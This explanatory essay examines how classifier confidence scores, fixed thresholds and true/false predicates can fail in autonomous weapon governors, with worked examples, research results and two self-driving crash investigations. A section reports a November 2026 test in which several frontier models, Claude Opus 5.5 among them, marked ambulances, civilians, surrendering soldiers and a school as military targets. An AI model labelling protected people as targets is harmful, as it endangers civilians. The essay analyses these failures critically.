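
Cloud and odd angles make familiar objects harder to recognise, but a network also misidentifies objects that are missing from its list of classes. Temperature scaling can bring a network's confidence scores into line with its accuracy on tanks and trucks, but if those are its only classes, the network will still label an ambulance as one of them.

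### A total of one, split among the listed classes

Suppose the makers of the drone in the worked example had left out the ambulance class and trained the network on only two classes, tank and military truck. An ambulance drives into the frame. It is boxy, has wheels and is about as long as a truck, so the network computes a logit of 0.2 for tank and 3.0 for military truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.057 and 0.943.

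Softmax scores always sum to one, so the network cannot give any score to "neither". The score of 0.943 is therefore conditional on the object being either a tank or a military truck, but the governor treats it as the unconditional probability that the object is a military truck. Because 0.943 exceeds the threshold of 0.90, the predicate is true. The rule that forbids attacks on ambulances is still in force, but no output of the network can make it apply.

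Engineers should add an ambulance class, but adding classes only covers objects that somebody thought of. They can also add an "other" class, but the network has to learn it from examples, and a few thousand pictures don't cover everything else in the world. A third option is to replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each class, so that all the scores can be low at once, though a strange object may still score high. If an ambulance does score low for every class, the system may leave it out of its description of the scene instead of mislabelling it.

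Classifiers in public radar research can be trained on few classes. MSTAR, a set of military radar images from the 1990s that researchers still use as a standard test, usually has ten. They include the T-72 tank, several armoured carriers, a supply truck and a bulldozer, but no ambulance, bus or fire engine. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on MSTAR about a decade ago, but the test images show only those ten types of vehicle, so this figure does not measure how a classifier handles any other type.

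### Why scores can rise with distance from the training data

It would be some comfort if scores fell as objects became stranger. For a very common family of networks, Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that they eventually do the opposite. Their paper is called *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data and how to mitigate the problem*. A ReLU is a small function inside the network that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof goes roughly like this:

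1. The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and adding or chaining such functions gives only more straight pieces. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input.
2. Take almost any input and multiply it by a growing number α. It moves outwards along a straight line. As there are only finitely many regions, the line at some point enters one that it never leaves.
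3. In that last region, each logit equals a constant plus α times a slope. Unless the steepest slopes tie, one class pulls ahead of the rest, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax depends only on the leads, so the score of that class goes to 1.

A network with a single input shows the effect. It reads a vehicle's length in metres and chooses between "car" and "lorry", having learned from cars of about 4 metres and lorries of about 8. It has one ReLU:

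h = max(0, length − 4)

The logit for lorry is 1.5 × h and the logit for car is always 3. The last column of the table divides both logits by a temperature of 3.

| Vehicle | Length | Score for "lorry" | Score for "lorry" at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 m | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Lorry | 8 m | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| City bus | 12 m | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| Railway wagon | 20 m | above 0.999999999 | 0.999 |

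The bus and the wagon get higher "lorry" scores than a real lorry does. Temperature scaling doesn't fix this, because a growing lead still grows after it is divided by a fixed number. Here scaling makes things worse, because a governor with a threshold of 0.90 now rejects the lorry and accepts the bus.

The theorem applies less directly to cameras than this example suggests, because it concerns inputs that move outwards without limit, and a pixel can't be brighter than white. It shows that nothing in the network's design forces the score for an ambulance down, but it doesn't prove that an ambulance within the normal range of pictures will get a high score. Hein and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, which is to show the network noise images during training, search near each one for the variant that gets the highest score, and penalise confidence there. This lowered the scores on many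 unfamiliar pictures in their experiments, but the theorem still applies to the retrained network.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The usual way to handle unfamiliar objects is to add a second check on whether the input resembles the training data. Researchers call inputs that don't resemble it *out-of-distribution*. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network typically gives a prediction whatever its input, and reviews methods for telling when not to rely on that prediction. Each method computes a familiarity score and rejects inputs that score below a cut-off.

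The simplest score is the confidence score itself, which is called *maximum softmax* when used this way. A governor with a confidence threshold of 0.90 already uses this detector, even if its designers didn't intend it to. The detector works to the extent that unfamiliar objects get lower maximum scores than familiar ones, but the ambulance scored 0.943 and passed the threshold.

The *energy* score keeps something that softmax throws away. Softmax looks only at the differences between logits, so it can't distinguish a picture that excites the network strongly from one that hardly does. The energy method adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm:

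S = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

For the logits 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 from the original example, S is 4.08. For 1.0, −2.0 and −2.5 it is 1.08. Both pictures get the same confidence score of 0.926, but the second has much lower logits, and unfamiliar pictures often do. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, so that high energy means unfamiliar.)

*Feature distance* uses the long list of numbers that represents a picture inside the network, just before the logits. An engineer records these lists for the training pictures, averages them for each class, and measures how far a new picture's list lies from the nearest average, in units of the usual spread. A variant measures the distance to the nearest individual training pictures. Capelli and colleagues compare the numbers at several layers with the pattern typical of the predicted class. In their own tests on two image networks,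 this outperformed existing methods and needed far less computing.

Engineers normally set the cut-off using familiar pictures alone. They compute the score for a held-out set of these pictures and pick the value that 95% of them exceed, so the detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs. The *false-positive rate at 95% recall* (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar at that cut-off. At an FPR95 of 0.66, 66 of every 100 unfamiliar objects pass.

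The other common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still have a poor FPR95, which matters because a weapon operates at one cut-off.

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, tested many detectors under the same conditions. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. "Similar" pictures show objects that resemble those classes but don't belong to any of them. "Very different" pictures include textures and plants.

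| Familiarity score | AUROC, similar | FPR95, similar | AUROC, very different | FPR95, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Distance to class averages | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

One of the best newer methods, which deletes most of the network's late internal numbers before computing the energy, cut the FPR95 to about 0.19 on pictures very different from the training data, but on similar ones it was still 0.63. Most progress has been on the easier problem, and the weapon's problem is closer to the harder one. An ambulance looks rather like a truck, so a detector that flags a photograph of gravel may still miss it.

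On a road with 950 vehicles of listed types and 50 ambulances, a detector with an FPR95 of 0.66 would reject about 48 of the listed vehicles and accept 33 of the ambulances.

Published results can also overstate how well a detector works. Some methods need examples of unfamiliar inputs to set their parameters. Capelli and colleagues test one such method in two ways, tuning it either on the same kind of unfamiliar data as in the test or on a different kind. They treat the first as an upper bound and the second as the realistic case, since nobody can specify in advance what the detector will encounter.

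Feature distance faces an added difficulty with overhead images. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, cloud and noise tended to change the features of overhead-trained encoders only a little, so a detector that measures such changes would probably have had little to detect. Those tests used known classes under bad conditions, but an encoder that produces similar features for a clear field and a clouded one may also produce similar features for two different boxy vehicles.

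### What familiar data alone can teach

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), by Zhen Fang and colleagues, examines mathematically whether more training data would close the gap. The learning method trains only on familiar examples, then must sort familiar inputs into their classes and flag everything else. Detection counts as learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the method's error approaches the lowest that any detector in its family could reach, whichever of the possible distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is the real one.

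If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, no method achieves this, however much data it has, because two worlds can supply the same training data but require different detectors. Suppose the length-reading network's makers have collected a million lorries, all 8 metres long. In one world, the unfamiliar vehicles are 12-metre buses, and the best detector accepts everything at 8 metres. In another, they are 8-metre fire engines that outnumber the lorries four to one, and the best detector rejects everything at 8 metres. Given the same training data, the method produces the same detector in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one.

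This kind of overlap occurs on battlefields, where a field ambulance built on a military truck chassis can look much like the truck in a thermal camera. Fang and colleagues also considered cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Even then, detection can't be learned in general if the family of detectors has limited flexibility and can accept an unlimited range of inputs. It can be learned under narrower conditions, for instance when the number of possible inputs is finite, there is no overlap and the family is rich enough to contain practically every detector.

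These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible unknown, but a detector could still work well on a particular road against the vehicles that actually use it. To claim that it does, its makers need knowledge of those vehicles, which no collection of tank pictures contains. The texture photographs that improved calibration in the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues helped in a similar way, by supplying examples from outside the list.

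### Models that accept any label in words

*Vision-language models* are trained on pictures and text together, so an operator can type the list of classes instead of collecting labelled pictures of each. The standard example is CLIP, which the US company OpenAI released in 2021. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, does the same with a phrase such as "a photo of an ambulance", and compares the two lists by their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step, in which CLIP multiplies each similarity by a fixed number, about 100 in the released model, and applies softmax. The scores therefore sum to one over whatever phrases the operator typed.

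Suppose CLIP gives a picture of an ambulance a similarity of 0.27 to "military truck" and 0.24 to "tank". With only those two phrases on the list, it scores "military truck" at 0.95. If the operator adds "ambulance", with a similarity of 0.29, the same model scores the same picture at 0.88 for "ambulance" and 0.12 for "military truck". The operator can fix the list in seconds without retraining the model, which is an advantage, but someone still has to think of adding "ambulance".

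Armies would probably adapt such a model before using it. One way is *prompt tuning*, which leaves the network unchanged and uses a handful of labelled pictures to adjust a few numbers placed in front of each class name. Sharifdeen and colleagues tuned models on 16 pictures per class, then tested them on those classes and on others left out of tuning. They used 11 image collections, including satellite photographs and types of aircraft. The tuned models were underconfident on the tuned classes and overconfident on the others. The researchers report that the original CLIP was reasonably well calibrated and that tuning made its calibration worse.

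This pattern is bad for a weapon, because if a developer tuned CLIP on tanks and trucks and relied on its general training for ambulances and school buses, the inflated scores would fall on the ambulances and school buses. Sharifdeen and colleagues add two penalties during tuning, one that keeps the gaps between logits even and one that keeps the class descriptions close to their original arrangement. Together these lowered the ECE on both tuned and new classes. With the first penalty alone, the ECE on new classes could rise, because widening the gap between the top two classes also makes a wrong top answer more confident.

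More recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Claude from its competitor Anthropic, write their answer as text instead of scoring a list. A developer who wants a confidence score from one of them can get it in several ways:

- **Token probability.** The model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "truck" 0.50, "lorry" 0.30 and "tank" 0.15, its confidence in "truck" is 0.50 by this measure, although 0.80 of the probability lies on words that mean the same thing. Not every commercial service reveals these numbers.
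- **Stated confidence.** The developer asks the model for a percentage. The model produces that number in the same way as any other text, and nothing in the process ties it to how often the answer is right.
- **Agreement between samples.** The developer asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording, and counts. Seven "truck" answers out of ten give 0.7. This exposes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next and misses those that the model makes every time.

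In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), Weihao Xuan and colleagues tested several kinds of vision-language model on several kinds of task and found that the models' stated confidence often differed greatly from their accuracy. The gap was smaller for models that work on the image while they reason, so the problem may shrink. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's token probabilities matched its accuracy well on exam questions before the training that turned it into an assistant, and much less well afterwards. GPT-4 is an older model and was answering questions in text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to pictures of vehicles.

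### Military labels from general-purpose models

In November 2026 Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published a direct test of such models as a source of target labels. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes how the company gave the models pictures taken by drones and satellites and asked where the people and targets were. The models did as asked most of the time, and civilians were often among those they marked. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), the tests covered 14 models from eight developers. They involved no weapons, and all strikes were simulated.

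The drone pictures showed a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, villages, ambulances and military vehicles. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports nearly 200 camera views. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* also lists journalists in visible press vests among those marked.

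These models are not limited to a fixed list of classes, and all of them can name an ambulance. The problem was the label the task required, "military target", which is partly a legal judgement. An unlimited vocabulary therefore fixes the failure of a network that has no word for ambulance, but still leaves ambulances inside the box labelled "military target".

The widely quoted percentages give the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target: 79% for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 71% for Opus 5.5 and 6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because the scenes contained real military vehicles, marking a target was not in itself a mistake. A low figure isn't evidence of better recognition either. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models mostly returned empty lists or declined to answer,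 and a model that did so for a field full of tanks would score just as low.

The satellite test has a clearer right answer. Vals used real satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. A US strike reportedly hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The photographs were from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall that had separated the school from the compound for years. When asked to identify military targets, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%). OpenAI's three models never marked it when given the same plain request.

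IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that a trial counted as marking the school if a box covered it or a marked point fell inside its outline. Some marks may therefore have come from a box drawn too large around the compound rather than from a judgement that the school was military, though a weapon guided by the box would behave the same way in either case. The tests don't show that any of these models played a part in the real strike, and 32 trials on a few photographs of one town can't give an error rate for schools in general.

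The 22 out of 32 can also serve as a rough agreement score, because it counts how often repeated attempts gave the same label. The score for "the school is a military target" would be 0.69, which a governor with a threshold of 0.90 would have rejected and one that took a majority vote would have accepted. The trials varied in the form of the request, so they aren't strictly repeats of one question, but their agreement score still gives some warning that a single response would not. In another exercise, a reply from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reproduced by Vals AI, has a field named "human_below" with the value "true", which is already a predicate and has no score attached. The model's reasoning included an observation that the picture seemed to show casualties, but the reply had no field for that.

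Labelling behaviour also changes between versions. NDTV reports that Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Grok's rate fell from 44% to 13% over the same period. A developer who had fitted a threshold or temperature to the old version of either model would need to refit it.

According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Anthropic replied that the tests assess Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any military operation. It also said that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The first point is fair, but a governor depends on image recognition.

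These models are too slow to steer a drone in real time and too large for its onboard computer. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals AI is more immediately concerned that someone will use them to label combat video in bulk and train a small targeting network on the labels. If the labels class ambulances as military vehicles, the small network will learn to do the same. A calibration test might not reveal the error. If the same large model also labelled the held-out pictures, every ambulance the network called a military vehicle would count as correct, and the ECE could be close to zero.

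## What is lost when a score becomes a yes or a no

Suppose the drone flies in clear weather over the kinds of vehicles it was trained on, and an engineer has fitted its temperature so that its scores match its accuracy. The governor still receives only "true" or "false". With a threshold of 0.90, detections at 0.91 and 0.999 both make the predicate "the target is a military truck" true, so every rule treats the two vehicles alike. But 90 of every 1,000 vehicles scored 0.91 are not military trucks, compared with one of every 1,000 scored 0.999.

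According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025), most systems that join a neural network to logical rules round scores in this way. In Wu and Yu's experiments with a simulated robot that stacks objects on a table, the accuracy of the facts their software extracted from images depended heavily on the threshold. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with every false or missing fact. One fixed threshold for all predicates gave 0.28, and a separate threshold for each kind of predicate gave 0.68.

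F1 penalizes a false fact and a missing fact equally, but in a weapon one of these errors is much worse than the other. The weapon's threshold should therefore depend on how bad each one is.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the target is lawful. C_wrong is the cost of attacking someone or something the weapon should have spared, and C_missed is the cost of letting a lawful target go. Correct decisions cost nothing. An attack then costs (1 − p) × C_wrong on average, and holding fire costs p × C_missed. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

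(1 − p) × C_wrong ≤ p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If a commander considers a wrongful killing 99 times worse than a missed target, the probability threshold for firing is 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard account of this rule in machine learning. Doctors had used a version of it since the 1970s to decide when a treatment is worth its risks.

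In the formula, the threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful killing is relative to a missed target, so every threshold implies a ratio between the two. A designer who picks 0.90 because it is a round number has implicitly treated a wrongful killing as nine times as bad as a missed target. Whether anyone should weigh a life this way is a question for law and ethics.

The harm done by a mistake also varies from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent credit card payment loses the whole amount, so it can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. Suppose that the ratio of 99 applies to each person killed. Attacking a motorcycle with one rider then requires a score of 0.99, and attacking a bus that may hold 40 people requires about 0.9997. A score of 0.995 should be enough for the motorcycle but not for the bus. A governor that receives only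 "the target is military: true" for both can't apply the stricter standard to the bus, because it doesn't have the score.

### When the scores run too high

The formula assumes that p is accurate. If answers scored 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, ten attacks in every 100 hit the wrong target, instead of the one that the designers decided to tolerate. By the designers' own weighting, those ten attacks do 990 units of harm, while holding fire all 100 times would have done 90. An error of nine points, far smaller than the gaps that Lehmann and colleagues measured under cloud, is therefore enough to make the weapon do more harm than if it never fired.

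A designer who expects some error can move the threshold to allow for it. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, worked out how far to move it when nobody knows whether the scores are too high or too low. For each threshold, they calculate the largest possible *regret*, the benefit lost compared with the best threshold in hindsight, and they choose the threshold where it is smallest. In their example, a treatment is worth giving to anyone whose risk of disease exceeds 0.05. A patient scored at 0.04 falls just short, but withholding treatment if the score is too low would do far more harm than treating needlessly if the score is too high, so treating can be the better choice. In tests on data from patients with brain injuries, this kind of caution led to better decisions in some realistic cases.

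Wrongly attacking is worse than wrongly holding fire, so caution raises the weapon's firing threshold. Suppose a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the scores may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, and the classifier gives a vehicle a perfect 1.00. If the vehicle is certainly military, holding fire loses one target. If the true probability is 0.95, the expected loss is 0.05 × 99, or 4.95, from attacking and 0.95 from holding fire, a difference of 4. The possible regret from attacking is therefore four times that from holding fire, and the ratio is higher at lower scores. On this reasoning, the weapon shouldn't fire at any score until its makers can show that its scores are within about 0.02 of the true probability.

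The best corrected networks in Hekler and colleagues' tests had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02 on familiar photographs. But the weapon needs its very highest scores to be that well calibrated, and a low average error doesn't guarantee this. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) explains that even perfect calibration guarantees only the best decisions possible from the scores alone. A system with uninformative scores will therefore still decide poorly.

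### Three true statements that are probably not all true

An attack usually depends on several predicates. Suppose the governor requires "the vehicle is a military truck", "no civilian is within the blast radius" and "the crew has not surrendered", and each has a calibrated score of 0.95. All three pass the 0.90 threshold, so the governor approves the attack. But the attack is lawful only if all three are true, which is less likely than any one of them being true.

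In 1,000 such attacks, each predicate is false 50 times. If the 150 mistakes fall in 150 different attacks, all three predicates are true in the other 850, a probability of 0.85. If the mistakes all fall in the same 50 attacks, the probability is 0.95. If the mistakes are independent, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, which is below the threshold that each predicate passed separately.

The probability that all three judgements are correct depends on what causes the mistakes. A dust cloud that spoils all three pushes it towards 0.95, and unrelated causes push it towards 0.857. Three "trues" don't show which case applies. The range of possible probabilities widens as predicates are added. For ten at 0.95 each, the probability that all are correct lies between 0.50 and 0.95, and it is 0.60 if the mistakes are independent. To guarantee at least 0.99 for three predicates, however their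 mistakes overlap, a designer would have to require about 0.997 for each.

The threshold discards low scores in the same way. Suppose five vehicles stand within the blast radius, and each has a 20% chance of being an ambulance. None of these probabilities is near the threshold, so the governor treats "an ambulance is within the blast radius" as false, and the rule that protects ambulances doesn't apply. If the five probabilities are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the vehicles is an ambulance.

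### The same detector on a civilian road

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of military objects (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95% of all others (its specificity). On a front line where 500 of 1,000 objects are military, it raises 475 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. On a road behind the front where 20 of 1,000 objects are military, it raises 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms are right.

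The detector works equally well in both places, and only the base rate has changed, as it did on the evacuation route. A designer who still has the scores can correct them. Elkan proved a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, provided that each kind of object looks the same as before. The formula is simplest in odds, which are p divided by 1 − p. The designer multiplies the classifier's odds by the odds of a military object in the new place and divides by the odds in the old one. The odds of a military object are 1 to 1 on the front line and 1 to 49 on the road, so the classifier's odds shrink by a factor of 49.

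| Score, calibrated where half the objects are military | Corrected probability where one in 50 is military |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 |

The governor treats two detections as the same fact, although their probabilities are 0.17 and 0.95. Once both scores have become "true", the correction can't separate them. An engineer who knows the detector's error rates can still work out the average probability for all its alarms on that road, but can't tell which alarms are doubtful.

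The designer would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected scores to about 0.9998 to keep the error rate that a threshold of 0.99 should give. Choosing that threshold requires knowing the base rate, and the mix of vehicles on a wartime road can change within an hour.

### Ten pictures of the same mistake

A camera takes many pictures of each target, and combining them looks like an easy way to become more certain. Suppose the target is equally likely to be a combatant or a civilian before the first frame, and a picture like that frame is four times as likely if the target is a combatant. The odds that it is a combatant are then 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If later frames are similar and each is independent evidence, the odds reach 256 to 1 after four frames, which is enough for a threshold of 0.99. After ten frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second, they reach 1,048,576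 to 1.

Suppose the target is a farmer carrying a long-handled tool that looks like a rifle from above. It looks like a rifle in every frame for the same reason, so the nine frames after the first add no evidence. The odds after ten frames are still 4 to 1, and the weapon should hold fire.

Real sequences lie somewhere between these extremes. A drone that circles the farmer gets new evidence from each side, while one that hovers gets very little. Elkan describes the general danger in *naive Bayes*, an older kind of classifier that treats every piece of evidence as independent. Its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, although it tends to rank cases in the right order.

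A designer can use labelled video to measure how often mistakes persist from frame to frame, and give repeated identifications less weight accordingly. A predicate such as "identified as a combatant in ten consecutive frames" doesn't include this discount, so it can sound like stronger confirmation than it is. The governor can't use it to distinguish ten separate views from what is effectively one.

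### How changing labels hid a pedestrian in Tempe

No public investigation has traced a death to a weapon's governor, but investigators have published detailed accounts of two crashes in which self-driving cars acted on wrong labels. In the first, a Volvo fitted with Uber's test software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

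The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Its software labelled every object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions. When the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
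|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

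The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. A record of her positions over those seconds would have shown something crossing the road at walking pace, whatever its label. The software lost that information because it discarded the record whenever the label changed.

The second design choice was a delay. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second before braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. That second began 1.2 seconds before the impact. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid her without exceeding its braking limit, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit her at 39 mph.

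The pause, like the weapon's threshold, reflects a judgement about which errors are worse. Uber accepted slower braking in real emergencies to reduce false alarms, and relied on the human operator to compensate for the delay.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The discarded history was one of several causes, and Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed.

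### A wrong fact and a pull-over rule in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and ran over her with its front wheel. It stopped, then set off again less than a tenth of a second later, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the causes by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, with some technical details blacked out. Under the taxi software's rules, a frontal collision called for an emergency stop, and a less serious one at the side could call for pulling over to the outermost lane. The software determined which kind had occurred from where its sensors had last tracked the object the car hit. The woman lay so low and so close to the car that its laser sensors could hardly detect her, and only one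 raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classed the collision as a side impact and applied the rule for side impacts.

The taxi would not have moved without a second error. It was already in the outermost lane, so the rule did not require it to move. But its stored map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software calculated that it still had to pull over.

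Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The rule for side impacts was sensible, but the software applied it to two false statements. Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the software had "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". The recall covered 950 copies of the software, and Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

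The software classified the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently in the last second before the impact, but the mislabeling made no difference because its collision rules treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. The designers had chosen a broad category that erred on the side of safety.

The taxi finally stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against her legs, and the mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggered a different rule, which didn't depend on what the software had labelled. Without that rule, the taxi might have dragged her as far as 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that once the car lost track of a pedestrian who had just been hit, it should have stayed still until someone in the remote assistance centre approved any movement. Staff there connected to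 the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

### What carries over to weapons

In both crashes, a rule led to harm because a statement about the scene was false, even though the information to correct it was available. In Tempe that information was the woman's earlier positions, and in San Francisco it was camera images in which the victim's legs were visible under the car. A governor that receives only predicates would have the same weakness if perception software discarded a target's history, or if no predicate existed for what the camera showed. Koopman's point about timing also applies, because a human supervisor can't veto an action that begins a twentieth of a second after the decision.

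The crashes provide less evidence about confidence scores. The NTSB's timeline lists labels and predicted paths without scores, and Exponent traced the Cruise error to a wrong position. Neither investigation found that a threshold was too low or that a classifier was overconfident, so we can't tell from the crashes how often calibration would have prevented harm.

A weapon can usually hold fire, which leaves the scene as it was, so a designer can make that the response to any doubtful label. A car in traffic often has no such option, because both braking and moving can hurt people. But people may try to fool a weapon's sensors, as the people of Zaporizhzhia do with plastic sheeting, and nobody was doing that in Tempe or San Francisco. A wrong label can also make a weapon aim at someone, rather than just fail to avoid them as a car might.

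Investigators in both cases had second-by-second records from the companies involved. Armies rarely release comparable records, so similar errors in weapons would be harder for outsiders to find.

### The case for hard labels

Rounding scores to true or false loses a lot of information, but one reason to build a governor this way is that engineers can check it completely. Ten predicates have 1,024 combinations of true and false, so a program can list the verdict for each one, and a lawyer can read the list. Even 20 predicates have only about a million combinations. If the governor instead received ten scores in steps of 0.01, there would be about 10²⁰ combinations. Engineers could still prove some general properties of such a system, but nobody could look at every case.

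Hard labels also make it easier to find what went wrong. After a wrongful attack, an investigator can see which predicates the system marked true and which rule they satisfied, then look for the predicate that was wrong. The Cruise investigation similarly found a specific false statement, that the collision was a side impact, and the company changed the part of the software that had produced it. Cruise says the updated car would have stayed where it was. If the software had combined hundreds of probabilities to make the decision, there might have been no single false statement to find.

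The law itself is written in categories. A hospital is protected or it has lost its protection, and a person is a civilian or a combatant. A rule that forbids an attack when a weighted sum exceeds 0.73 is hard to trace to any article, and someone would still have to defend the 0.73. (How certain an attacker must be is a separate question in law.)

A fixed threshold can also make a classifier easier to test. If the base rate and the harm from each kind of error never change, the threshold never has to move, and the classifier doesn't need to be calibrated over the whole range of scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that for a single fixed threshold it is enough to know how often the classifier's yes answers are right and how often its no answers are right. Testers can estimate these two numbers more easily than a whole reliability diagram. But both numbers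 depend on the base rate. In the earlier example, 95% of the detector's alarms were right on the front line and only 28% on the road behind it, with the same threshold.

The strongest reply to these arguments is that a system can keep its categories without discarding its scores. Wu and Yu's robot reasons with readable predicates such as "this block is on that one", each with a score attached, and it takes a closer look when a score is low. Rules that use probabilities have drawbacks, and the scores may be wrong. But a system could log "military truck: true, 0.91" beside the verdict with no loss of simplicity, and an investigator could then tell a narrow pass from a near certainty.

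A weapon either fires or doesn't, so every design has to turn scores into a decision at some point. If this happens only at the end, the system can first combine the predicates, correct for the base rate and discount repeated frames, but it won't produce the complete list of verdicts.

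## Prohibitions that fail when nothing is detected

In the worked example, the governor treated "a hospital is within the blast radius" as false because the stored map showed no hospital. The predicate was false by default, and no classifier had scored the place for "hospital". Governors treat many predicates as false in this way, and temperature scaling can't help in these cases because there is no score to scale.

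A rule that allows a strike because no protected person or object was detected relies on the *closed-world assumption*, which counts any statement not on record as false. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named it in 1978, in work on databases. A traveller who finds no 14:00 flight to Oslo in an airline's timetable can correctly conclude that there isn't one, because the airline both runs the flights and writes the timetable. The assumption is not justified around a target, because nobody has a complete list of the hospitals, ambulances and people with raised hands there.

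### The landmark rule when no landmark is on record

The cultural-property rule in the Georgia Tech governor applies when the target has been discriminated AND the target is near a cultural landmark. The governor gives permission only if every active prohibition evaluates to false. Before it evaluates any of them, a separate check stops the attack if the target's identity is too uncertain. That gives four cases:

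| Target discriminated | Landmark on record | Prohibition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Blocked by the prohibition |
| Yes | No | False | Goes on to the next check |
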